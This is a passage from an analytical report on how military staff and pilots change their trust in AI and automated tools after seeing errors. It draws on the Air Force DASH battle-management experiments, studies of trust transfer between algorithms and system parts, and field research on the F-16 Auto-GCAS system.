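A visible error should change these figures, sometimes by enough to justify giving up the tool. Suppose an officer finds several errors in a week and concludes that 40% of generated paragraphs contain one, instead of 10%. If each repair takes as long as before, the average per paragraph rises to 6 minutes, and the tool still saves 12 minutes a paragraph. But one paragraph in 50 now goes out with an error, so the saving disappears once a missed error causes a loss of more than 600 minutes. The officer could reasonably keep the tool for routine reports and stop using it for orders.

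Whether giving up the model is a mistake also depends on the mix of work. A section that produces 10 paragraphs and 100 citations would save 165 minutes by using the model for the paragraphs but lose 200 by using it for the citations. Giving up the model would be better than using it for everything, but it would still be a mistake, because the section could use the model for paragraphs alone.

Selective use requires somebody to learn which tasks to give the model. An officer who writes three order paragraphs a year would save about 50 minutes, too little to justify a two-hour training course. A section that writes hundreds could save enough time to justify testing the model on each kind of work and retesting it when it changes. Giving up is also reasonable where nobody can check the output, or where another tool does the same work better. Switching from one model on GenAI.mil to a better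 one is not disuse.

The person who saves time with the tool is often not the one who suffers from its errors. The drafter saves 16.5 minutes, while a battalion two levels down may lose days, or lives, because of a wrong boundary. The drafter may therefore keep using a tool that harms the unit as a whole. Conversely, an officer who signs the order may take the blame for the model's error but get no credit for the time it saved, and so may give up a tool that would benefit the unit overall.

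### Unworkable plans in the Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force compared people and AI tools directly in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams built tools for battle managers, who match aircraft, weapons and sensors to targets and other tasks. The battle managers tried the tools in simulated combat. The experiments are only a partial test of language models, because it is unclear from the published accounts which tools used one.

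In the first experiment, in April 2025, American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With AI, they made decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The colonel in charge said that machine errors were on par with human error. Since the AI run came second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

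The second experiment, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the series, told reporters in September that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But he said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

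The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the fullest version of Claude's example, in which a tool proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* also reports it. The error is closer to an omission than to the hallucinations in The War Zone's headline, because the weapon and the target could both be real and correctly described. Only someone who thought about the clouds would see that the plan would fail. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks.

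The Department of War's more positive official release, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reported that the software was about as accurate as people. It also reported that in one case, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The two accounts are compatible, because the tools could have produced unworkable plans about as often as people did. But neither account includes an error rate for the people, so nobody outside the experiment can check the comparison.

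The tool's speed helps less when someone has to check its plans. Suppose 70% of the plans are valid and an officer needs three valid ones. Checking one at a time, the officer would go through about 4.3 plans on average. At two minutes per plan, this takes just under nine minutes, compared with the 16 minutes people needed to plan by hand. At four minutes per plan, it takes about 17 minutes, so the tool saves no time unless human-written plans need checking too.

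Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is more than anyone could check. The tools ranked their recommendations so a battle manager could start at the top of the list, but this helps only if the ranking puts the workable plans first. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle management programs, spoke at the same conference, which Air & Space Forces Magazine covered. He said AI should at first have narrow uses, in which operators have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. Results are easier to check in such uses, and the checks are more reliable.

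### The tool that beat the planners

In the third experiment, in September 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools that generated whole courses of action, such as plans for a long-range strike or for moving aircraft to another base. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which gives the Air Force's own account, people took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best tool scored 97%, and the tools could generate plans in under a minute. A commander who had given up AI after the second experiment and faced the same problems would have had to weed out 52 bad plans in every 100, compared with 3 from the best tool.

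The team's director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the conditions favoured the AI tools. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them one hour for problems that involved several services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of the material, while the best tools retained all of it.

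The 97% is also the score of only the best tool. Its developers had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form the software could use. A headquarters would have to repeat that work whenever its data changed. Neither account gives scores for the other tools or the number of plans behind the percentages. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can outperform people on unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't show that the tool would beat an experienced staff on familiar ones. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

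It is also unclear whether the fault Claude described was gone. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that weather was not a primary focus, but in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* the squadron commander called it a key focus. A tool could score 97% in such a test and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, but that result also depends on how closely they could check the output in the time they had.

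The experiments support continuing to develop such tools after they fail. They are weaker evidence about whether an individual user should keep using one, because the third experiment tested newly built tools on a different task. The Air Force could ask the developers to fix a fault, and many of the same companies returned for the next event. A staff officer with a finished product usually has to use it as it is or give it up.

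### How the operators responded to the errors

The battle managers who spoke publicly did not describe giving up on the tools. Captain Steven Mohan said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the tools sometimes produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message in the second experiment. He took this as a sign that the Air Force could organise its data better. Another participant said the tools often explained their rankings, which made battle managers more confident in their decisions.

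Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical when the third experiment began. She told Henley that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions", and that this had increased her trust because they gave her a good foundation to build on. She seems to have counted an imperfect plan as a success because she expected to finish it herself. Such a plan is worthwhile if checking and completing it takes less time than starting from nothing. An 80% solution may easily meet that condition if it has an obvious gap, but may not if it has a hidden fault.

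These accounts are weak evidence about how often users give up. The participants had come to help develop the tools and could watch developers beside them fix faults. Air Force public affairs staff also chose which participants to quote in the official articles. None of the accounts records how often an operator ignored a recommendation after an earlier one had failed.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in one workflow. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, a captain said that the team now had time for five or six tasks in the 50 to 60 minutes that one had taken a week earlier. That would be a large saving even if some of it came from practice, but the captain did not say how long the team spent checking. The Air Force was still analysing the data, and its account of a later experiment, Henley's *DAF accelerates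 joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, describes faster decisions but gives no error rate. A unit deciding whether to adopt the tools would need that rate, and its own planners' error rate on the same problems, to judge whether the time saved was worth the errors that got through.

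## Whether doubt spreads to tasks the model does well

An officer asks a language model for a manual reference, and the model cites a paragraph that does not exist. Six months later, the officer must decide whether to let the same model summarise a report, whether to ask a different model for references, and whether to try the first model's new version. The false reference gives the officer some evidence for each decision, but it is stronger evidence about references than about summaries, and stronger evidence about the version that made the error than about the new one.

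Transfer of distrust is the spread of doubt from something that failed to something that did not. Doubt can spread from one task to another within a tool, from one tool to another, or from an old version to a new one. If an officer's trust in a model's references falls by 40 points and their trust in its summaries falls by 10, a quarter of the loss has transferred. Some transfer is usually reasonable, because the same program, or one trained in much the same way, produces both outputs. Too much transfer makes trust less specific than it should be, and the officer may give up useful help.

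### From one tool to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested whether one algorithm's failure leads people to expect failure from another. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, 205 online workers read an article based on a real case in Arkansas, where a recalculation cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. The article attributed the recalculation to either an algorithm or a person. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm (or another person) was to make errors in calculations for the state of Kentucky.

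The table shows the average ratings in seven of the studies, from 1 (unlikely to fail) to 7 (likely to fail). The last column, d, is the difference between the two ratings in standard deviations.

| What had gone wrong | Participants | Another algorithm | Another person | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security benefits | 300 people, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
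| Fraud checks | 202 people with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Family assistance | 201 parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints | 200 online workers | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |
| Child abuse monitoring | 200 people | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

The effect is consistent but mostly modest. If we paired a random reader of the algorithm article with a random reader of the article about a person, the algorithm reader would expect failure more strongly in about 60% of pairs at a d of 0.35, and in about 76% at a d of 0.99.

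Longoni and colleagues argue that people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's because they see algorithms as more alike. In the study on unemployment benefits, participants rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing such work across the country were to one another. Algorithms averaged 5.60 and people 4.46, and this gap statistically accounted for about 70% of the difference in expected failure. Participants gave these ratings after predicting failure, so some may have called the algorithms similar to justify their predictions. Participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no detectable difference to how widely they spread the blame.

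The next study tested this explanation by changing how similar people believed algorithms to be. Some of its 403 participants read that states hire different contractors, so their algorithms share very few similarities. They rated the second algorithm's expected failure at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among the other participants. The rating for a second person was about 4.4 in both groups. The difference for algorithms suggests that a general dislike of them does not explain the other results, since such a dislike should not fade when people learn that algorithms differ from one another. Without this comparison, the higher ratings for algorithms could have meant only that people expected them to do worse all along, because everybody in these studies read about a failure.

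Longoni and colleagues found the effect only among people who were fairly uncomfortable with new technology, though the average participant was uncomfortable enough to show it. The effect also disappeared when participants learned that a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. Participants may have expected this person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which is different from trusting the algorithm. A staff that reviews every draft might therefore accept a second model and still expect it to make things up.

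All the failures were also clear-cut, and participants read short descriptions of them rather than experiencing them at work. The studies are therefore a fair model for an officer who hears about the misidentified Chinese cargo and then opens GenAI.mil. The public accounts do not identify the chatbot, so the officer cannot limit the blame to one tool.

The officer also has better grounds for generalising than the participants did. Language models trained on much the same text are likely to share weaknesses, whereas different contractors may build two states' benefit systems quite differently. But the officer would be wrong to extend the doubt to a route-planning program that shares only the label "AI".

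### From one part of a system to the rest

Before language models, researchers studied systems with several automated parts. When one part fails, users with component-specific trust lose trust only in that part, while users with system-wide trust also lose some trust in the parts that still work.

In the earliest experiments, people lost trust only in the part that failed. In John Lee and Neville Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, one of three subsystems occasionally failed, and participants kept their trust in the other two. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) contrasts this with later experiments, in which doubt about one part usually lowered trust in the others too, though by less.

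In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people steer a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), the aids in Keller and Rice's 2010 work were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. An unreliable aid reduced participants' trust in the reliable one beside it.

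With two gauges, the faulty aid was half of the system, so doubting the whole system was understandable. Stephen Rice and a colleague therefore repeated the experiment with four gauges, and a third team used eight, only one of which had an aid that could be unreliable. Doubt still spread, and in the experiment with eight gauges, false alarms spread it more than missed faults did. An invented control measure resembles a false alarm because it reports something that isn't there, while an omitted task resembles a miss. If the result carries over to text, inventions would damage a model's general reputation more than omissions would, but none of these experiments involved reading prose.

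Doubt also spreads when people only imagine a failure. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to picture a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the fault. Those who imagined the fault trusted the masks less, and also the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens in the seats. Another 120 people imagined a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light and then trusted its brakes and power steering less. The researchers tested about a dozen personal characteristics, including age, income and knowledge of automation. Only how negatively people said they felt when automation fails predicted who would lose more trust in the working devices.

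These passengers may have been reasoning sensibly, since one company maintains both the masks and the landing gear, and a fault in one may be a sign of careless maintenance. The surveys could not distinguish this reasoning from a general distrust of machines. Rice and colleagues also acknowledge that trained pilots might respond differently in a real aircraft.

Making the parts of a system look different does not seem to be enough to stop doubt spreading between them. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which people worked with four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Participants generalised from a faulty drone to the others as much as when all four looked alike. In another drone experiment, feedback on each component's performance helped people tell the drones apart, but one unreliable drone still lowered trust in the rest.

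Lopez and colleagues had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Some students had one assistant for the whole house, and others had a different assistant, with its own name and voice, for each room. The automation worked in every room at first, but then became only 60% reliable in one of them. Students with a single assistant changed their trust ratings for all four rooms, while students with four assistants lowered their ratings only for the faulty room. But both groups cut back their use of automation only in the faulty room.

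The students could report a general unease and still make the right choice in each room. Measuring trust alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that a single voice leads people to reject working automation. Their task made these choices easy because they heard after every trial whether each light was correct. An officer gets no such feedback on most of a model's output, and may have only a general unease to go on.

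A chat window is more like Lopez and colleagues' single assistant than their four separate ones, because the same model summarises a report, suggests a boundary and corrects the spelling, all under one name and in one tone. Their result suggests that a staff's doubts might stay more specific to the tool that made the error if each job had its own named tool. However, the separation would be partly false if the same model ran behind every name.

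### What one answer leads people to expect of the next

Users of a language model have to decide which of its tasks to group together, and similarity seems to guide that decision. *Multi-device trust transfer* cites research by Soh and others on people who watched one robot do different tasks. Trust from an earlier task carried over to a later one, and more carried over when the tasks were alike.

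Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured such inferences for language models on a large scale. Each participant first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. The participant then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate:

change in belief = estimate after seeing the other answer − estimate before

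The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements. The questions came from 79 sets that developers use to test models, and covered reasoning puzzles and subjects such as law, mathematics and literature. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate, so they evidently did not judge the whole model by one wrong answer.

Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people's beliefs would change. For 10,000 random pairs of questions, it predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. These figures don't measure how large the revisions were. Revisions were more likely when the two questions covered related subjects. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change what people expected on a question about metabolism, but a right answer about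 a television sitcom did not affect what they expected in arithmetic.

By this pattern, an officer who finds a false paragraph reference would doubt the model's other references and perhaps its unit designations, but probably not its grammar. That is close to what the officer should do. However, the participants had no work that depended on the answer, and they saw only one answer each time. A single result also may not show what happens after five or six errors in different subjects, when a user might start to suspect the whole tool.

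Confidence spreads in the same way, and sometimes wrongly. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. If users recognize this, they will give it only arithmetic, and all its answers will be right. The second can also solve advanced calculus problems but fails at elementary calculus. Users may well assume that a model that can do advanced calculus can also do elementary calculus. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong. The more capable model does worse in use because its abilities do not follow the pattern people expect.

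The researchers tested eight real models for this problem by comparing each model's answers with what people would probably expect after seeing one answer. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best for users willing to rely on a model that was more likely right than wrong. It ranked last for users who wanted 99% certainty, although the scores at that level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. In one example, people who saw another model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones have different gaps. But a staff officer today could make the same kind of inference by trusting a model's march timings because the scheme of manoeuvre they support is well written.

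### Errors on tasks that people find easy

The difficulty of a task also affects how far doubt spreads. Vafa and colleagues' predictions suggest that when a model answers an easy question about colour correctly, people hardly change their expectations of how it will do on a hard chemistry question, but they are more likely to change them if it gets the colour question wrong. People judge each other in a similar way, since someone who cannot add two-digit numbers is unlikely to be good at algebra, but someone who can add them may not be good at it either.

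Earlier experiments with an automated aid show that this reasoning affects decisions as well as beliefs. Participants searched for targets with an aid that missed some, either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones, depending on the participant. Those who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less on difficult trials and disagreed with it more often there, even though it missed no targets on those trials. They disagreed more than participants whose aid did miss targets on difficult trials, and their overall performance suffered as a result. A second experiment, in which the aid's mistakes included false alarms, gave similar results.

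These participants made a bad inference about a machine because the targets that were hard for them were not the same ones that were hard for it. People easily spot a target whose shape stands out, but an aid may depend on some other feature that the target lacks. The blatant mistakes in Müller-Trede and colleagues' experiments may have put people off for a similar reason.

### How much doubt one error justifies

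Whether a user doubts a language model too much on other tasks after seeing an error depends on what the error implies about the model as a whole. Suppose a user believes there is a 20% chance that the model is generally unreliable and an 80% chance that it is weak only on some tasks. The user then sees one of two errors. The probabilities below are invented.

| Error | Probability if the model is generally unreliable | Probability if it is weak only in places | Chance that it is generally unreliable, after the error |
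|---|---|---|---|
| False citation | 0.30 | 0.25 | 23% |
| Blunder on an easy task | 0.30 | 0.02 | 79% |

For the false citation, the user multiplies each starting belief by the probability of the error under that belief, which gives 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The new chance that the model is generally unreliable is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.20), or 23%. For the blunder, the first product is again 0.06, but the second is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, so the chance is 0.06 / 0.076, or 79%.

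A generally unreliable model is equally likely to give a false citation or fail at an easy task. The two results differ because a model with only local weaknesses often gets citations wrong but hardly ever fails at an easy task. The user would expect a false citation from either kind of model, so seeing one barely helps to tell them apart.

The change in belief also affects what the user should expect of other work. Suppose a generally unreliable model fails at a different easy task 30% of the time, and a generally reliable one fails 2% of the time. Before seeing any error, the user should expect failure 7.6% of the time (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2%). After the false citation this rises to 8.5%, and after the blunder to 24%. Dropping the model for every easy task would therefore be much easier to defend after the blunder than after the citation, which raises the expected failure rate by less than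 one percentage point.

Later successes also count as evidence. A generally unreliable model gets an easy task right 70% of the time and the other kind 98%, so each success on an easy task makes it less likely that the model is generally unreliable. Eight such successes in a row would lower the user's estimate of that probability from 79% back to about 20%.

### Where people's sense of difficulty misleads them

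The 79% depends mostly on the 0.02 chance that a sound model fails at an easy task. A user might choose that number by thinking of colleagues. An officer who can write an operations order can also count the coffee mugs in a photograph, and if he could not, his commander would be right to worry about the order. With language models, success at the hard task is a much less reliable sign of success at the easy one.

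*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are simple for people but that models can still get wrong. In one, the model has to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote starting questions and kept only those that were easy to explain, needed no special knowledge and would make a failure look absurd. At least one of five models available in May and June 2026 also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

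By November, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when a model had to get all four variants right across repeated attempts, though each of the five could solve every group of questions at least some of the time. Kelly and colleagues note that the same technology has produced formally verified progress on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem.

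People also can't predict which easy questions a model will fail from how difficult the questions seem. The questions all look easy to a person, but 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) breaks this down further, with 31% of the wrong answers involving a misjudged position, direction or path in an image and 23% involving miscounted objects. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

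A staff could easily run into these weaknesses. Suppose an officer uploads a photograph of a vehicle park, asks how many trucks are in it and gets an obviously wrong answer. The error is a good reason to doubt the model's reading of other images, including the graphics on a map, but it is weak evidence about how well the model summarises a written order. In the example above, if even a sound model has a 0.15 chance of miscounting such a photograph, the error raises the chance that the model is generally unreliable from 20% to only 33%, instead of 79%.

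The exam does not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in ordinary work, because its questions were derived from ones a model had already gotten wrong. Even on these, the best models missed only 2% to 4% on a single try. A blunder on a simple question in plain text is therefore still fairly strong evidence that something is wrong. But a user who asks enough questions will eventually see one. A model that is right 97% of the time has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 50 tries, and the user may remember that error much longer than the correct answers.

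Other recent tests of vision agree that people and models have different strengths, though not completely different ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026) consists of 2,876 questions about images that people find easy, and it too found consistent weaknesses in models. *FlowBench* (2026) tested judgements about where things are in a scene, including after something has moved. People were right 87% of the time on questions such as which object is closer to another, and 71% on questions about which or how many objects are near something. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, scored 94% and 86%, so its lead was largest on the questions that people found harder. It still found the same questions harder than the others. People's sense of difficulty was thus a fair guide to the order of the model's scores, but a poor guide to their level. (People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so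 the comparison is only approximate.)

### Doubts left over from an older version

A doubt that was accurate when the user formed it can become wrong when the model changes. For example, the web page for SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions on everyday reasoning, including trick questions, used to state that people without specialist knowledge outperformed every tested model. Nine people had averaged 83.7%, and the best model, Claude Fable, had scored 81.9%. The SimpleBench team has since struck out that statement and the words "Still Surpasses" in the page's heading, presumably because a newer model overtook the human score. Someone who read the earlier page and still avoids giving models such questions is relying on a comparison the team has withdrawn.

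*Humanity's First Exam* shows similar improvement over a shorter period. At least one model had failed each starting question in May or June 2026, and by November the best models nearly always got such questions right on the first try. This is an imperfect measure of progress because the five earlier models included small, fast ones and a single failure was enough to qualify a question. Still, an officer who saw one of those failures in June and then avoided similar tasks would, by November, have been avoiding many that a leading model could do.

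It is less clear how much distrust users carry over to a new version. Participants in Pesenti and colleagues' face experiment did not seem to hold a system's earlier errors against it after a supposed update, but they had been told of the update and had to keep using the system. An officer who has stopped using a chatbot has no reason to notice a new version, especially if the developer keeps the old name. Lopez and colleagues' experiment with voice assistants suggests that a shared name and voice may encourage people to treat different things as one, but the researchers varied the voices of parts within one system, not of successive versions.

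Users should keep some of their doubts about a model after an update. A new version may count better because its developers improved its vision, but it still has no access to the phase lines of a staff's next exercise. Doubt about a skill therefore tends to become outdated sooner than doubt about facts the model cannot access. An officer who distrusts a model's phase lines should reconsider when the staff connects it to the current order, even if the model has not changed.

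Users can also misjudge a tool by averaging their experience of two versions. Suppose an officer checked 20 references from the old version and found 8 false, then checked 20 from the new one and found 1 false. The combined error rate is 9 in 40, or 22.5%, which describes neither version. If the new version were still wrong 40% of the time, a sample of 20 would contain at most one false reference only about once in 2,000 attempts, so the officer can be nearly certain that the tool has improved. But the sample is too small to show that the true error rate is as low as 5%, because a tool that got a quarter of its references wrong would do this well about 2% of the time.

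## What is known about military users in particular

Most experiments on how people react to errors tested students or online workers. A staff officer knows the work better than those participants did and can check an answer against the manual. The officer also signs the finished product and may have a commander who wants people to use the tools. Any of these differences could change what the officer does after an error.

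None of the studies described so far measured how officers or soldiers relied on a language model after noticing it make an error. The national security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues discounted an adviser's advice without having seen it fail. The captains at Fort Polk and the Air Force's battle managers saw tools fail and kept using them, but their accounts do not record how their checking or requests changed afterwards.

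An early exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting came close to collecting such a record. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes how students there planned ways of deterring an adversary using Hermes, a language model that the company Scale AI built and loaded with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. The team taught the students how to question the model, logged their questions and talked with them informally, partly to see whether and when it hallucinated.

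Jensen and Tadross judged Hermes outstanding at helping students with questions about doctrine. They do not report how many false answers the students found, or whether students who found one changed what they asked for afterwards, which the log of questions might have shown. Tadross also managed Scale AI's defence accounts, so the article is not disinterested.

### Fighter pilots and the collision avoidance system

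The closest field evidence concerns fighter pilots and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which is much simpler than a language model. When an F-16 is about to fly into the ground, Auto-GCAS takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and hands control back. The designers intended it for moments when the pilot is overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Its most unwelcome error is the nuisance activation, in which it pulls up although the pilot has the situation under control.

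Two papers report on 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS, apparently the same group in both. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) describes them as 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65, with a median of two and a half years' experience of the system. They filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) concludes that these pilots trusted the system mainly because it had shown it could avoid false alarms.

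Earlier systems, which only warned the pilot, were prone to false alarms, so the designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) worked hard to avoid needless interventions. In test flights, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort and rated their anxiety. The results showed how long an automatic system could wait before acting. Auto-GCAS takes over 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that it did not act sooner than they would have.

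The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked "do not impede" the pilot above avoiding a collision. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. A system that prevents 98% of such crashes when it is on would prevent only 49% overall if pilots left it on for half of the dangerous flights, far fewer than a system that prevents 90% and is always left on.

These interviews are good evidence that pilots care about false alarms, but weaker evidence of how pilots react to one, because the system they trusted had very few. To learn how a nuisance activation affects trust, researchers would have to follow pilots who had experienced one and compare them with pilots who had not.

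Koltai and colleagues also asked the pilots to mark their initial and final trust on a graph, against how capable they thought the system was, and eleven did. They tended to begin with too little trust and end slightly below the line where trust matches capability. The researchers call the remaining gap healthy scepticism, which pilots described as an integral part of their training. Because the pilots rated both trust and capability themselves, the graph shows how they saw the change but not whether their trust matched the system's actual reliability.

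Test pilots are also unusual users because they helped develop the system. Most strongly agreed that they trusted its engineers and managers and could talk honestly with them. A major who finds that a language model has invented a military unit in a draft has no such access to the model's developers. A former senior military official interviewed in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* guessed that AI companies had one or two people on site, if any, to help day-to-day users.

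### Credited saves, faults and the off switch

The Air Force added Auto-GCAS to its F-16 fleet in September 2014, and researchers then set out to study the pilots who flew with it in regular service. Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, describes a planned four-year study with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. By then the system had already been credited with saving an F-16 in Syria, in February 2015. A later Air Force Research Laboratory page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since its introduction.

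*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results from F-16 pilots. The pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. They based their trust on its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, and attributed its faults to hardware problems. They also reported that activations did not harm reputation, which the researchers had not expected.

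Blaming the hardware may have kept pilots from doubting the rest of the system. A pilot who thinks a sensor failed has reason to distrust that sensor until someone replaces it, but little reason to distrust the logic that decides when to pull up. A staff also needs to limit its distrust to the part that failed, provided it has identified that part correctly. This is harder for users of a language model. An officer who receives a false paragraph reference may be unable to tell whether the search found the wrong manual or the model invented the paragraph.

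Staff work also has no close equivalent to the saves that pilots credit to automation. A pilot whose aircraft pulls itself out of a dive will remember it and tell other pilots. When a model gets a boundary right in an annex, nobody remarks on it or credits the model with preventing an accident. If vivid successes help pilots forgive faults, staff officers will have fewer such successes to weigh against an invented phase line.

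In a separate online survey of 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots, only about 12% (roughly 17) had ever experienced an activation, good or bad. The others must have based their opinions on training, what they knew of the design and other pilots' stories.

Neither paper on the test pilots reports how often anyone switched the system off, but researchers have measured this among civilian pilots using other safety systems in a simulator. Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew scenarios in which an attacker interfered with their collision avoidance, ground proximity warning or instrument landing system. Each attack increased distrust of the affected system, and in each case at least a third of the pilots switched it off entirely.

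That result shows that trained professionals will stop using an important safety device during a flight if it misleads them. They were not necessarily wrong to do so, since the system was unreliable during the attack. Leaving it off after the interference ended would have been disuse.

There are other reasons why pilots are an imperfect guide to headquarters staff. Auto-GCAS does one job, and a conscious pilot will almost always notice when it acts. A language model does dozens of jobs, and its user may never learn which answers were wrong. A pilot who switches off a good system also risks his or her own life, while a staff officer who gives up a useful tool mostly loses time. Pilots may therefore have stronger reasons to give Auto-GCAS another chance than planners have to go back to a chatbot.

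### Features of military work that might matter

Four features of military life could make users react differently from the civilians in the experiments. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Feature | Possible effect after an error | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stories of failure passing through a unit | People who never saw the error lose trust | Partly supported, by interviews with test pilots |
| Pressure from above to use the tools | People keep using a tool they distrust | Pressure supported, effect conjectural |
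| Personal answerability for a signed product | People check more, or stop using the tool | Conjectural |
| Frequent changes of post | A unit forgets what the tool gets wrong | Conjectural |

Koltai and colleagues found several false stories about Auto-GCAS. One was gossip that the system did not work, based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it installed. Some pilots also believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system. The researchers attribute the misinformation to the military's heavy use of acronyms, the similar names of several systems, the long development and possibly rumours from opponents. They warn that such misinformation can create distrust, but they did not measure its effect on pilots' trust in the system or use of it.

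Similar confusion could arise with GenAI.mil, which has more than one model. An officer who hears that "the AI" made up a battalion may not learn which model did it, or whether that model was on the platform at all.

Stories can also make a rare error common knowledge. Suppose each of 20 people in a section has a 5% chance of catching a serious fabrication in a given month. The chance that at least one of them does is 64%, and by the next morning all 20 may have heard about it. Someone who hears the story from three colleagues may even count it as three errors. In the running count, with equal weights, an officer's trust, starting from α = 8 and β = 2, would fall from 0.80 to 0.62, instead of to 0.73 for a single error.

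Good reports about a tool also spread between peers. The test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it than when a manager or an engineer did. If staff officers are similar, one respected planner's account of a model giving a false boundary could affect colleagues' trust more than a good deal of official encouragement, and so could the same planner's account of a model saving a night's work.

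Official encouragement to use AI is well documented. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, was urging people to use GenAI.mil. Collins reported that the Pentagon's AI office set up the platform's task force to speed adoption. The former official quoted by Washington Technology said the war itself also creates pressure, because after about two weeks of fighting a force has worked through its prepared list of targets and commanders want to know how fast the staff can produce more.

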